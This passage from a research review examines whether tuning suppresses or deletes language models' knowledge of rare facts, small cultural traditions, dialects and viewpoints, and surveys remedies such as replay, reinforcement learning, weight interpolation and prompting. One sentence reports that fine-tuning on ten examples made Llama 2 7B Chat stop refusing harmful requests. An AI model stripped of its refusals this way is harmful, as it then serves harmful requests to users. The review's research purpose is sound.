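Some recent benchmarks test specific traditions. *TreeProbe* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,719 questions on Tibetan medicine, based on its founding text, the *Four Tantras*. Each multiple-choice question has one correct answer and three wrong ones. One wrong answer misapplies a Tibetan concept, another is what a doctor of Chinese medicine would say, and the third is what a doctor trained in biomedicine would say.

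Six tuned models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 41% and 61% on questions about Tibetan medicine when given no examples. Guessing would score 25%. The models did best on lifestyle advice (62% to 91%) and much worse on diagnosing diseases (31% to 50%). The researchers suggest that other medical traditions give similar advice on treatment, whereas diagnosis depends on Tibetan medicine's own theory of three humors. The questions were in Tibetan, so some errors may come from trouble with the language.

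*TreeProbe* also reports that models drift from Tibetan reasoning towards Chinese medicine or biomedicine. Its main measure of drift is positive whenever a model picks the two foreign answers, combined, more often than the wrong Tibetan one. But a model choosing at random among these three wrong answers would pick a foreign one twice as often as the Tibetan one, so a positive score alone doesn't show that the model favors foreign medicine.

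In *BhashaBench V1* (2025), models did worse on Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine, than on Indian law. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu built a test from Igbo sources and had native speakers check it. Most models showed poor knowledge of the culture even in English, and switching to Igbo mainly worsened their language rather than their knowledge. This differs from the pumpkin example, where the model had learned the fact and needed only a mention of Japan to produce it.

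None of these three studies compares base models with tuned ones. A limited search of recent preprints on folk medicine, minority religions and Indigenous knowledge found no such comparison either, and it did not cover oral history. It therefore remains an open question whether tuning has damaged models' knowledge of any particular small tradition.

### The same symptoms before tuning

A base model that saw little about a culture in pretraining can behave much like a tuned model that has lost knowledge of it. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, showed this with the base model OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. For each of 110 cultures, they had the model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Vietnamese. My neighbor is probably wearing" 300 times for clothing and 300 times for food. They then searched the training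 text for documents linking each clothing or food item to each culture. They counted an item as memorized for a culture if its link to that culture was much stronger than its links to others.

For 65 of the 110 cultures, the model produced no memorized clothing items. Generic items such as jeans and shirts made up 91% of its clothing answers, and memorized items made up less than 1%. For food, 79% of answers were generic and 4% were memorized. Cultures that appeared in more documents had more memorized items. The model also often assigned items from more common cultures to less common ones, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbor.

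Missing details, generic answers and borrowing from a better-known culture can thus all occur without tuning. Some generic answers are realistic, since a Vietnamese neighbor is probably wearing jeans. The model may still store an item that never appeared in 300 samples. Badhe and colleagues point out that common sampling settings discard the least probable tokens, which can prevent any model, tuned or not, from giving a correct but rare answer.

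Post-training could still make the problem worse, because its data contains much less cultural content than pretraining data. For *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a model to label cultural content in public training sets. They found it in 65% of sampled pretraining documents, but in 12% of the SFT prompts used for Olmo 3, 18% of the prompts in a popular preference set and 0.8% of the prompts in a reasoning set that was mostly math.

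The real drop in cultural examples is probably smaller than the measured one. The pretraining sample contained 100,000 English documents and 10,000 for each other language, a far higher share of non-English text than many models are trained on. The researchers also labelled whole documents in pretraining but only the prompts in post-training. A lack of cultural examples in post-training doesn't by itself erase knowledge, and Sahu and colleagues say they don't know how much cultural knowledge post-training overwrites.

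OLMo would be a good model for testing whether tuning erodes cultural knowledge, because its developers also released a tuned version. Li and colleagues used that version only to write definitions of the memorized items. Researchers could give it the same unfinished sentences about neighbors, and ask it the same questions in chat, to see whether it still produces the few specific foods and clothes that the base model had learned.

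## Is the missing knowledge suppressed or deleted?

Whether a tuned model's missing facts are suppressed or deleted affects how developers can restore them. Developers may be able to recover suppressed facts without knowing which ones are missing, but they need to know which facts were deleted to reteach them.

Most of the forgetting that researchers have examined closely looks like suppression. But they have mainly examined well-learned facts in small experiments, and they have not yet applied the most informative test to the rare facts that released tuned models get wrong.

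### What each answer predicts

| Test | If the fact is suppressed | If the fact is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| A different prompt | Some prompt brings the answer back | No prompt does better than guessing |
| Repeated sampling | The answer turns up occasionally, given enough samples | It turns up no more often than a guess would |
| Probing internal states | A classifier trained on other facts ranks the right answer above wrong ones | The classifier does no better than chance |
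| Brief retraining on other facts | The model recalls facts that the retraining never mentioned | The model answers in the right format but still gets those facts wrong |

Prompting and sampling don't change the model's weights, so they can't teach it anything lasting. Recovering a fact with these methods is evidence that it was suppressed, as long as the result beats guessing and the prompt doesn't give the answer away, but failing to recover it doesn't show that it was deleted. Probing has the same weakness, since a simple classifier may miss a fact that the model stores in a complicated form.

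Retraining can change how a model handles a whole type of question, so it may recover facts when prompts fail to, but it can also teach the model those facts again. If the training material states the area of Lake Vygozero, the model will get Vygozero right afterwards whether it had lost the fact or merely stopped giving it. Researchers can separate recovery from relearning only by leaving every tested fact out of the material. Training on the areas of other lakes may get the model answering such questions again without giving it the area of Vygozero. Researchers can then test a comparison group of facts that the model never learned, to see how many of the new right answers are just better guesses.

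Psychologists have an older method for cases where reteaching is unavoidable. If people relearn a forgotten list faster than they learn a new one, some memory of the forgotten list must have remained. Palit and colleagues note that neural networks also show this effect, called "savings".

### Retraining on other facts

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran the retraining test on invented facts. They trained a language model from scratch on statements giving the birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city of 100,000 made-up people. They then taught it to answer questions about those people, and afterwards trained it on 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of this final stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

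To find out whether the facts had been deleted, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in training, trained each for one pass on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. The copy from step 150 answered nearly all of these test questions correctly, and the copy from the end of the last stage answered 96%. Almost all of the forgetting was therefore suppression, which they call "spurious forgetting". They attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a given kind of question.

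This is a favorable case for recovery because the model had learned the biographies almost perfectly, whereas real models often barely learn rare facts. The retraining was also extensive, using half of the original questions. In a second test, on behavior rather than facts, recovery took far less data. Training on ten examples made Llama 2 7B Chat stop refusing harmful requests, and training on ten refusals brought its refusal rate back from 0% to about 99%.

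Suppressed facts can also return without any retraining on old material, as they did in the collapse and recovery that Palit and colleagues observed. Their simplified memory model suggests why the facts survived. Suppose the old answers are European cities and the new ones are all American. Early in fine-tuning, the model answers every question with an American city. But if its choices are limited to European cities, it still ranks the right one first for most of the old facts. The new training has raised the American cities above the European ones and left the order within each group mostly intact.

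Their edit to OLMo 2 1B restored most of the old facts by removing one direction from each weight update, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is useful evidence for the same reason that retraining on other facts is. The edit does use the original weights, which the researchers need to work out what fine-tuning changed. But one direction per weight matrix is unlikely to carry many separate facts, so most of the restored facts were probably still in the fine-tuned weights.

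In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to retrain three tuned models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on real facts. They rewarded correct answers given without reasoning and removed every test question that asked about a fact in the training set.

| Model | PopQA before | PopQA after | SimpleQA before | SimpleQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.5% | 31.4% | 5.4% | 4.7% |
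| OLMo 2 7B | 21.1% | 27.5% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.0% | 22.3% | 4.2% | 3.9% |

The gains on PopQA suggest that tuned models store more rare facts than they produce in their answers. But ordinary SFT on the same training questions raised Llama's score to 29.5% and Qwen's to 22.1%, almost as much as reinforcement learning did, so part of the gain may come from learning the answer format, or which answers are common, rather than from better access to rare facts. On SimpleQA, which has much harder questions, the models hardly improved. Either those facts were never stored, or this kind of training can't help the models recall them.

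All three models had already been through their developers' post-training, so the experiment can't show whether that training hid the facts or whether the base models would have struggled with the same questions.

### Mistaking the task

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed one explanation for why a model may fail to give a fact it still stores. They suggested that a model implicitly infers which task it faces. As *Knowing but Not Saying* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the argument, fine-tuning shifts this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data, so other abilities stop appearing, but asking in a different way can still bring them out.

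Chen and colleagues' experiment fits this account. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical exam questions, with answers that gave an option and an explanation. The model's score on TriviaQA, which asks open trivia questions, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, and its PopQA score fell from 19.3% to 11.6%. Its score on the non-medical subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test, rose slightly. The tests might have covered different facts, so the researchers also asked some of the trivia questions in both formats. Accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8% on the open versions but barely changed on the multiple-choice versions.

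They then looked at 300 trivia questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly after it. In 77% of cases, the problem was the format of the answer. For example, the model might give the right name and then add an unrequested explanation, which exact-match scoring marks as wrong. Many of the missing facts were therefore probably already in the model's answers. Putting four worked examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the 300 answers, so most of the facts were still accessible.

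Rare facts may not recover as easily. None of the 300 questions came from PopQA, where the fine-tuned model lost 40% of its correct answers, compared with 32% on TriviaQA. Some of the 300 answers also named the wrong person or thing, which is a factual error whatever the cause.

*InstructReplay* (2026) reports a similar split in small tuned models trained on new facts. Their scores on tests with written answers collapsed and their answers got shorter, while their MMLU scores, which came from the probabilities of the listed options, barely moved. These contrasts are good evidence that some trace of the knowledge remains, but it may still be damaged, since recognizing a correct answer is easier than recalling it.

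### Knowledge visible only from inside

If a fact is in the weights, a model's internal states may reveal it even when the answers don't. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how often this happens. For each question, they collected right and wrong candidate answers, scored every candidate, and calculated

knowledge = pairs with the right answer scored higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

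The score for a candidate answer can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability that the model would generate that answer or label it true when prompted. It can also come from a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state while the model processes the question and the candidate.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B had to name the company that produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1%. It never wrote the fullest answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples. Pairing each of the two right candidates with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The model's probabilities of writing each answer ranked the right one higher in three pairs, while the classifier did so in all eight.

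Gekhman and colleagues ran the test on tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They trained the classifier on other questions and made sure its training revealed none of the tested facts. On average, the internal measure showed 40% more knowledge than the best external one, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

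Some of the 9% may be due to chance. The researchers had to add the right answer to the candidates, and a classifier comparing it with only a few wrong answers will sometimes rank it first by luck. A clue in the question, such as the word "Volvo", can also help. But chance is unlikely to explain the overall gap, which was statistically significant for every model and every type of question.

The study included no base models. Testing a base model and its tuned version this way would help distinguish suppression from deletion. If tuning suppresses facts, the external score should fall while the internal score stays the same, and if tuning deletes facts, both should fall.

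A few studies have made partial comparisons of this kind. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B store facts about cities in nearly identical places. This makes wholesale reorganization unlikely, but a fact can weaken without changing location. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the same two versions on questions where the prompt sometimes includes an opinion favoring a wrong answer. Tuning left the components that retrieve the right answer almost unchanged, but it more than doubled the average effect of the strongest components that carry the stated opinion, from 0.051 to 0.116. A model can therefore fail to give a fact it still stores because a competing signal has become stronger.

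Another comparison, however, suggests that tuning can weaken the information inside a model as well as its use. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) examined how models represent who performs the second action in sentences like "Ana promised Ben to leave". In Llama 3.2 3B, a classifier's best score from the internal states fell from 95.8% in the base model to 75.0% in the tuned one. In Qwen3 1.7B, it fell only from 98.6% to 95.8%. But the test had just 48 items and concerned information in the prompt rather than facts from memory.

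### Facts that models store but don't recall

Calderon and colleagues ran the largest study of facts that models store but fail to recall, and its results depend on the thresholds it uses. Each model answered every question eight times and passed if more than half of the gradable answers were right. Two tasks supply the preceding Wikipedia passage and ask the model to complete the sentence or answer a direct question. The study counts a fact as encoded if the model passes either task, but as known only if it passes all four questions asked without the passage.

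The best models encoded nearly all of the facts, but rarity affected how well they recalled them:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Gain in recall from step-by-step reasoning | 11.3 points | 20.1 points |

Reasoning models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those they had not encoded. This difference suggests that reasoning helps a model retrieve what it has stored, since encoding should matter less if the models were mainly working out the answers from other facts. The best models still couldn't recall 11% to 12% of the facts.

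Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from how the two are defined. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any one question, with or without the passage, and each result was independent. It would pass at least one of two questions 99% of the time, but all four only 66% of the time. A third of its facts would look stored but unrecalled, although the passage had made no difference. The real effect is smaller because results for the same fact tend to be correlated, but requiring a pass on all four questions can also magnify a modest difference between popular and rare facts.

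Smaller models may store fewer of the facts. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, 85% of the facts failed the encoding test at 1 billion parameters and 23% failed at 27 billion. So the finding that nearly everything is stored doesn't extend to the tuned Gemma 3 27B, which has one of the clearest known losses of recall.

The study included no base models, so its results can't show whether tuning made the facts hard to recall. One of the encoding tasks is to complete ordinary text, which suits base models well, so researchers could run it on both the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B. Facts that only the base version encodes would be good candidates for knowledge that tuning deleted.

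### The evidence for real loss

Some forgetting is hard to reverse. In experiments by Palit and colleagues, removing the shared shift helped only with old facts whose answers lay outside the range of the new ones. It barely helped when old and new facts drew on the same answers, because the damage came from gradual changes specific to each fact. Ordinary tuning data probably causes some of this damage, since its answers include countries, names and dates that also appear in older facts.

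Kaplan and colleagues found signs of such damage inside the model in their experiment on interference between similar facts. They measured how far its internal representations of real cities moved during fine-tuning on new places. The representations shifted by about 5% as the model learned the answer format. The shift stayed at that level when the new places had random identifiers for names, but grew to about 11% when the names resembled those of real cities. The model also forgot more with the similar names.

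But a fact may survive a change to its representation. Kaplan and colleagues allow that interference may disrupt access to a fact without erasing it. In their memory model, new facts add competing links but don't remove the old ones. As thousands of new links accumulate, an old link becomes harder to distinguish from the surrounding noise. Past some point, no test could tell a suppressed fact from a deleted one, so suppression and deletion may be two ends of a scale.

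The main evidence of deletion in released models is the fall in Gemma 3's sampling ceilings. Khalil and Mourad are inconsistent about whether the lower ceiling for Gemma 3 27B comes from the completion prompt or the chat prompt, but this matters little because the tuned model did about equally badly with both.

The number of samples is a bigger problem. If an answer has probability *p* of appearing in each sample, the chance that it is absent from all *n* samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest value of *p* reasonably compatible with never seeing the answer.

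| Samples without the right answer | Highest plausible chance per sample |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A tuned model could still give an area as its answer one time in five even if that area never appeared in a dozen samples. Tuned models' answers also vary less, so a right answer that is the model's second choice will tend to appear less often after tuning, even if the model stores it as well as before.

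Larger samples don't settle whether the knowledge is suppressed or deleted either. Yang and colleagues examined questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, that their models had got wrong before reinforcement learning. The retrained models got about 52% of the questions right when the correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 earlier samples, and 6% to 13% right when it had never appeared. Some of the correct answers in that last group may be lucky guesses, but the result fits the finding in *Inside-Out* that a model can recognize answers it almost never writes.

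Researchers could check whether the missing facts in Gemma 3 were suppressed or deleted by listing the places whose areas only the base version gives correctly, briefly training the tuned version on the areas of other places, and then testing it on the listed ones. None of the studies described here has run this test on facts using a released base model and its tuned version.

### Facts, dialects and viewpoints

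Suppression explains most losses of well-learned facts after fine-tuning better than deletion does. The losses are often too sudden for deletion, and prompts, edits to the weights or training on other facts reverse much of them. Memorized text behaves similarly. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that a base model can reproduce long passages that its tuned version almost never reproduces, and that further training brings most of them back.

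Recovery is more doubtful for rare facts. They probably start with weaker links, so the same amount of interference leaves less to recover, and nobody has shown that the facts missing from the tuned Gemma 3 models can be brought back. Some facts are probably outranked by other answers, while others are too faint to retrieve, but existing tests can't determine the proportion of each.

The case for suppression is stronger for dialects that the base model wrote often. Fanar's base model often wrote Egyptian Arabic, for example, and the tuned version could still write it when asked. Retraining is a less informative test for dialects than for facts, because any text in a dialect also teaches the dialect. A model that recovers the general style of Egyptian Arabic may still have lost some of the dialect's less common words and idioms, and current dialect scores wouldn't reveal that loss.

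When fine-tuning affects viewpoints, it usually changes what a model offers by default, which doesn't require any loss of knowledge. Retraining on recognition restored Llama 3.1's steerability after one-sided training. But the retraining material included the opposing principles, so by the strict standard used for facts, the model may have relearned them. Better evidence of suppression is that the model could still argue for the opposing side in its own words before the retraining. Those experiments dealt with broad values such as individualism, which come up constantly in pretraining text. Representing a small sect or a little-known political movement also takes specific knowledge of what its members believe and why, and that knowledge is as easily lost as any other rare fact.

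## How can the loss be avoided or reversed?

Developers can counter the loss during tuning, after it, or when people use the model. Remedies applied after tuning work only if the missing knowledge still exists somewhere, such as in the tuned weights, a saved copy of the base model or a web page. Remedies also differ in what they restore. Making answers more varied is easy, but it achieves little if they all make the same point in different words.

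### Replaying older text during tuning

One way to prevent forgetting is replay, which mixes text like the model's pretraining data into later training. OpenAI used replay to train InstructGPT in 2022, and it reduced the model's losses but didn't eliminate them. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls replay the most widely adopted defense against forgetting, but finds that it can't replace including specialist material early in training.

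Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, use the old text differently. Instead of training the model to predict it, they minimize

error on the new material + *λ* × KL(original model, tuned model) on the replayed text,

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The model doesn't have to learn the replayed text, only to keep its predictions about it unchanged.

This difference mattered when they taught a small tuned model, Llama 3.2 1B, to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Llama's pretraining data is not public, so they replayed Olmo 3's. Training the model to predict this text caused more forgetting than using no replay, possibly because the text was also new to the model. Applying the KL penalty to the same text removed almost all the forgetting.

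The penalty worked equally well on text that Llama wrote itself. Given only the marker that opens a document, the model produced text that looked like pretraining data, including a passage on the origins of Cinderella and the first lines of a Python program. Developers can therefore use replay even if they don't have the original training text.

The evidence that replay protects rare knowledge is indirect. Marek and colleagues measured forgetting with MMLU and two tests of science and common sense, which mostly cover widely known facts. A lake mentioned once in a billion tokens probably won't appear in 10 million tokens of replay. Replay could still protect such facts by limiting how much the shared weights change. Self-distillation, which also penalizes changes in a model's outputs, protected facts that its training data never mentioned, but the model knew those facts well.

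Replay is also less effective when a model has little spare capacity. A model with 6 million parameters, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could not improve its Spanish without getting worse at English, even with the penalty. The same kind of model could improve its Spanish without this loss after pretraining on only 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues found little sign of a capacity limit in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so the problem may affect only very small models with very long training.

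The main drawback of replaying pretraining text is that it lengthens training. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, note that if a share *ρ* of the training steps uses replayed text, training takes 1/(1 − *ρ*) times as many steps. Replaying as much old text as new therefore doubles the length of training. But replay may also help the model learn the new material, especially if that material was rare in pretraining. When Kotha and Liang trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque, adding general web text raised its accuracy on a Basque common-sense test by 2%.

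Replay can only protect what the model still has when the replay begins. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes training Nemotron 3 Super, an already tuned model, further while replaying examples from its earlier post-training and new examples it generated. This helps preserve the tuned model's skills, but it is unlikely to restore factual knowledge that the first round of tuning damaged.

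### Training on the model's own answers

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one wording 50% of the time, correctly in another wording 30% of the time, and wrongly 20% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards every correct answer equally can remove the wrong answers and keep the two correct wordings in their original proportion, at 62.5% and 37.5%. SFT on examples that always use the second wording raises that wording to 100%. Both models are always right, but the KL divergence from the starting model is 0.22 in the first case and 1.20 in the second.

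In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that this is why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards finds the fully correct solution closest to the starting model.

They also trained a tuned Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on math, chemistry and the use of software tools. Reinforcement learning without an explicit KL penalty improved the model at the new tasks and hardly changed its scores on six older benchmarks. SFT brought similar improvements but much larger losses, especially in the math experiment. In a comparison of four methods, the two that trained the model on its own answers caused less forgetting, whether or not the model also learned from wrong answers.

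*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also attributes reduced forgetting to training on a model's own answers, based on tests with Llama and Qwen models. It suggests that answers close to what the current model would write may be enough, which would avoid generating new ones at every step.

SFT can cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning if its examples stay close to what the model would already say. In an experiment with a small image classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels that required the least change in the model's outputs. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Across methods, the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for the classifier and 71% for the language model. Developers could monitor this divergence without testing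 every fact the model might lose. But the researchers checked it against general benchmarks, so it may not predict the loss of rare facts as well.

The advantage of reinforcement learning is also less clear in released models. Harmon and colleagues found similar patterns of forgetting after SFT and reinforcement learning in reasoning models, so they did not analyze the two separately. Because those models differ in many ways besides the training method, the controlled experiments are better evidence about the method's effect, but not about how much it helps in a full pipeline.

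Training on the model's own answers helps preserve minority viewpoints only if the reward is the same for each view, as it was for the two wordings in the example.

### Rewarding accurate facts

Reinforcement learning can also target factual recall directly, but checking every sentence a model writes is slow. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, propose a faster method, CorVer. For each sentence, a small model extracts a subject and an object, such as "Michigan" and "Glen Rice", and a program counts how often they appear near each other in Wikipedia. The sentence's reward is -0.2 for a count of zero, -0.1 for 1 to 4, 0 for 5 to 19, and 0.1 for 20 or more. The model being trained also gets a separate reward if its final answer is correct.

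The counts are a rough guide to whether a sentence is correct. In a check of 700 sentences, 81% of those with a count of at least 20 were correct, compared with 24% of those with a count of zero.

CorVer raised the PopQA scores of all six tuned models in the study. The table shows the gains in percentage points, with the questions split into quarters by the popularity of their subjects.

| Model | Least popular | Second quarter | Third quarter | Most popular |
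|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.3 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 8.6 | 7.1 | 13.8 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 12.4 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 20.2 |
| Average | 7.0 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 12.3 |

Every model gained most on popular subjects, so the method widened the gap in points between the most and least popular quarters. The proportional gains could look different, because models usually start with lower scores on obscure subjects, but Fan and colleagues don't give the starting scores for each quarter.

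Most of the improvement probably comes from better access to facts the model had already stored. Qwen3 8B was trained on 16 answers to each of at most 300 questions, and it then answered about 870 more PopQA questions correctly. It is unlikely to have learned that many new facts from so few questions. However, the training also penalized refusals, so some of the new correct answers may be guesses on questions it would previously have refused to answer.

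The Wikipedia counts seem to help. In Llama 3.2 3B, rewarding only correct answers and formatting raised the PopQA score from 18.5% to 20.1%, while the full method raised it to 26.3%. For two of the models, training took under two hours on average on one data-center chip.

The method may penalize true statements about obscure subjects. In a quiz, a correct final answer can make up for this penalty, but an essay about a village festival has no answer key. If developers used the counts alone to reward such essays, the model could learn to leave out true details that Wikipedia seldom mentions. The study doesn't compare the models with their pretrained base versions, so it doesn't show whether CorVer restores what those versions could recall.

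### Setting a target mix of views

Accuracy rewards don't help with questions that have several legitimate answers. For these, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, which adds a second penalty to the usual objective of RLHF. Training maximizes

average reward − (1/*β*) × KL(tuned model, starting model) − (1/*η*) × KL(model's mix of views, target mix).

The target mix states how often each view should appear across the model's answers. A smaller *η* pulls the model more strongly towards it.

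They prove that, if training fully succeeds on a given prompt, each view's share is proportional to

(share under reward training alone)^(1 − *α*) × (target share)^*α*, where *α* = *β*/(*β* + *η*).

This is a weighted geometric average of the two shares, rescaled so that the shares of all views add up to 1. Within each view, the relative probabilities of different answers are the same as under reward training alone, so the model can still favor well-written answers for each side.

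Suppose a view's target share is 40% of answers, but reward training alone would reduce it to 3%. With equal weights (*η* = *β*), *α* is one half, and the geometric average uses square roots. Before normalizing, the view's value is √(0.03 × 0.40), or 0.110, and the opposing view's is √(0.97 × 0.60), or 0.763. Dividing 0.110 by the sum of the two gives about 13%. This is lower than the ordinary average of 21.5% because a geometric average is closer to the smaller number. Getting near the target requires a much stronger penalty.

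| Weight on the target (*α*) | Share of the less common view |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 1/2 | 13% |
| 3/4 | 24% |
| 9/10 | 33% |
| 1 | 40% |

The second penalty also stops a view from disappearing as the reward gets stronger. If the opposing view receives 1 point more reward and *η* stays at 1, a view with a 40% target levels off at about 20% of answers as *β* grows, whereas under ordinary RLHF its share would approach zero.

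The experiments so far are preliminary. Dierking and colleagues did two training runs on one 8-billion-parameter model, using 467 prompts about everyday values in each. Each run rewarded one side of one cultural dimension and set a target mix for another. Divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in the first run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the second, where the reward and the target partly conflicted. The usual collapse still occurred on the rewarded dimensions. In the first run, for example, the average probability of the rewarded side rose from 43% early in training to 97%.

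The theorem doesn't cover these runs, because training matched the mix of views across all relevant prompts rather than for each prompt. A model could meet a 50–50 target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. Someone who asked only one of those questions would never see the opposing view. The researchers argue that the overall mix may be the more natural target, since people rarely ask the same question repeatedly. They haven't tested whether the method preserves steerability. Recognition retraining, by contrast, restored steerability but left the one-sided default mostly in place.

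In this method the developer also has to choose the target, and Dierking and colleagues leave open how. Matching a population's opinions requires deciding which population counts, and a view held by one person in a thousand would still appear in only one answer in a thousand. Giving each view an equal share would make small groups more visible, but would also promote fringe positions. The developer must also decide how to divide opinion into views and which questions call for a mix. Neither target in the experiments gave any share to neutral answers, which made the model take sides more often in the second run. For many users, an answer that explains both sides would be more useful.

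Spectrum Tuning, Sorensen and colleagues' method, relies less on a central choice of which views the model adopts. It trains a model to fit many distributions of answers, so that the model can pick up a particular person's or group's views from examples in the prompt. On multiple-choice tasks from new sources, models trained this way were about as accurate as their base models in 10 of 15 comparisons, better in three and worse in two. They also gave the real answers more probability than the base models did in 14 of the 15. The method therefore seems to preserve an ability that ordinary tuning often weakens. Whoever supplies the examples determines which views the model adopts, but the model still needs a default for users who supply none.

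### Scaling back the tuning

If a developer has published both the base and tuned weights, anyone can create a model in between without further training. Partial adaptation sets the weights to

base weights + *λ* × (tuned weights − base weights),

where *λ* is 0 for the base model and 1 for the tuned one.

The earlier example of interference shows why applying only part of a change might recover a fact. Learning about the invented city of Bergadena raised Greece's score for Milan from 2.0 to 3.4, above Italy's 3.0. Applying half of that change gives Greece 2.7, so Italy again scores higher. In a real network, the effects of a change don't simply scale with its size, so this method has to be tested.

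*Improving Instruct Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tried nine values of *λ* on 18 open models. It scored each version on 21 language tasks, with worked examples in the prompt, and measured how often a judge preferred that version's answers to those of a GPT-4 model. The table shows five of the 18 models.

| Model | Base score | Tuned score | Best score (*λ*) | Change in win rate from tuned model |
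|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 (2/8) | −16.6 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 (4/8) | −15.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.6 | 58.2 | 59.6 (4/8) | −6.5 points |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 62.5 | 63.1 | 64.1 (5/8) | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 (5/8) | −0.9 points |

For 17 of the 18 models, some version between the base and tuned models beat both, though by at most 2.5 points. Picking the best of nine scores exaggerates the gains a little, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern. The in-between versions followed instructions less well than the tuned models, by a large margin for some models and a negligible one for others. İrsoy and colleagues found that larger models could often give up some of their tuning with almost no loss. The tasks were in English and included classification and extracting information from text, so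 the gains may reflect better use of examples rather than better recall of rare facts.

Averaging the base and tuned weights, often called model merging, is the same calculation. Harmon and colleagues cite *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024), which found that averaging reduced the losses from RLHF. But in their own experiments, mixing in even a small share of the starting weights made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B worse and severely damaged OpenThinker3-7B, a reasoning model. An earlier OpenThinker model improved slightly overall but still forgot a moderate amount.

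Harmon and colleagues suspect that the weights of these models had moved too far from their starting points for averaging to work well. Code and reasoning training may change a model more than the instruction tuning that İrsoy and colleagues studied. Harmon and colleagues also compared the merged models mainly with the tuned ones, which shows what the tuned models lose through merging more clearly than which forgotten facts merging restores. Nobody seems to have tried the obvious test of asking for the areas of lakes from versions of Gemma 3 27B whose weights lie between those of the base and tuned models.

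Developers can also use the difference between tuned and base weights to avoid repeating all of post-training when they teach a model more of a small language. Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi (2025), in *DIPLomA*, trained a base model further on Basque text, with some English replay, then added this difference so that the model could follow instructions. They report an average relative improvement of 50 points over strong baselines in Basque, and similar or larger gains in Welsh and Swahili. The method does not restore what tuning removed.

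### What users can do

Users can't change the weights of most models, but they can change the prompt. Adding worked examples is the simplest way to recover suppressed knowledge. A few examples recovered most of the trivia answers that one model had stopped giving after fine-tuning, and led a tuned Arabic model to produce more dialect. Asking the model to think first also helps, especially with obscure facts. Both methods make the prompt or answer longer, and neither can recover deleted knowledge.

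Repeated sampling gives a rare answer more chances to appear, but each extra answer takes more computation. It works less well after tuning because samples from a tuned model keep repeating a few familiar answers, as *PRISM* (2026) notes. (This paper is unrelated to the set of value-laden questions of the same name.) The user must also be able to recognize the right answer. Running tests makes this easy for a program, but it is hard to do for a fact such as the area of an obscure lake.

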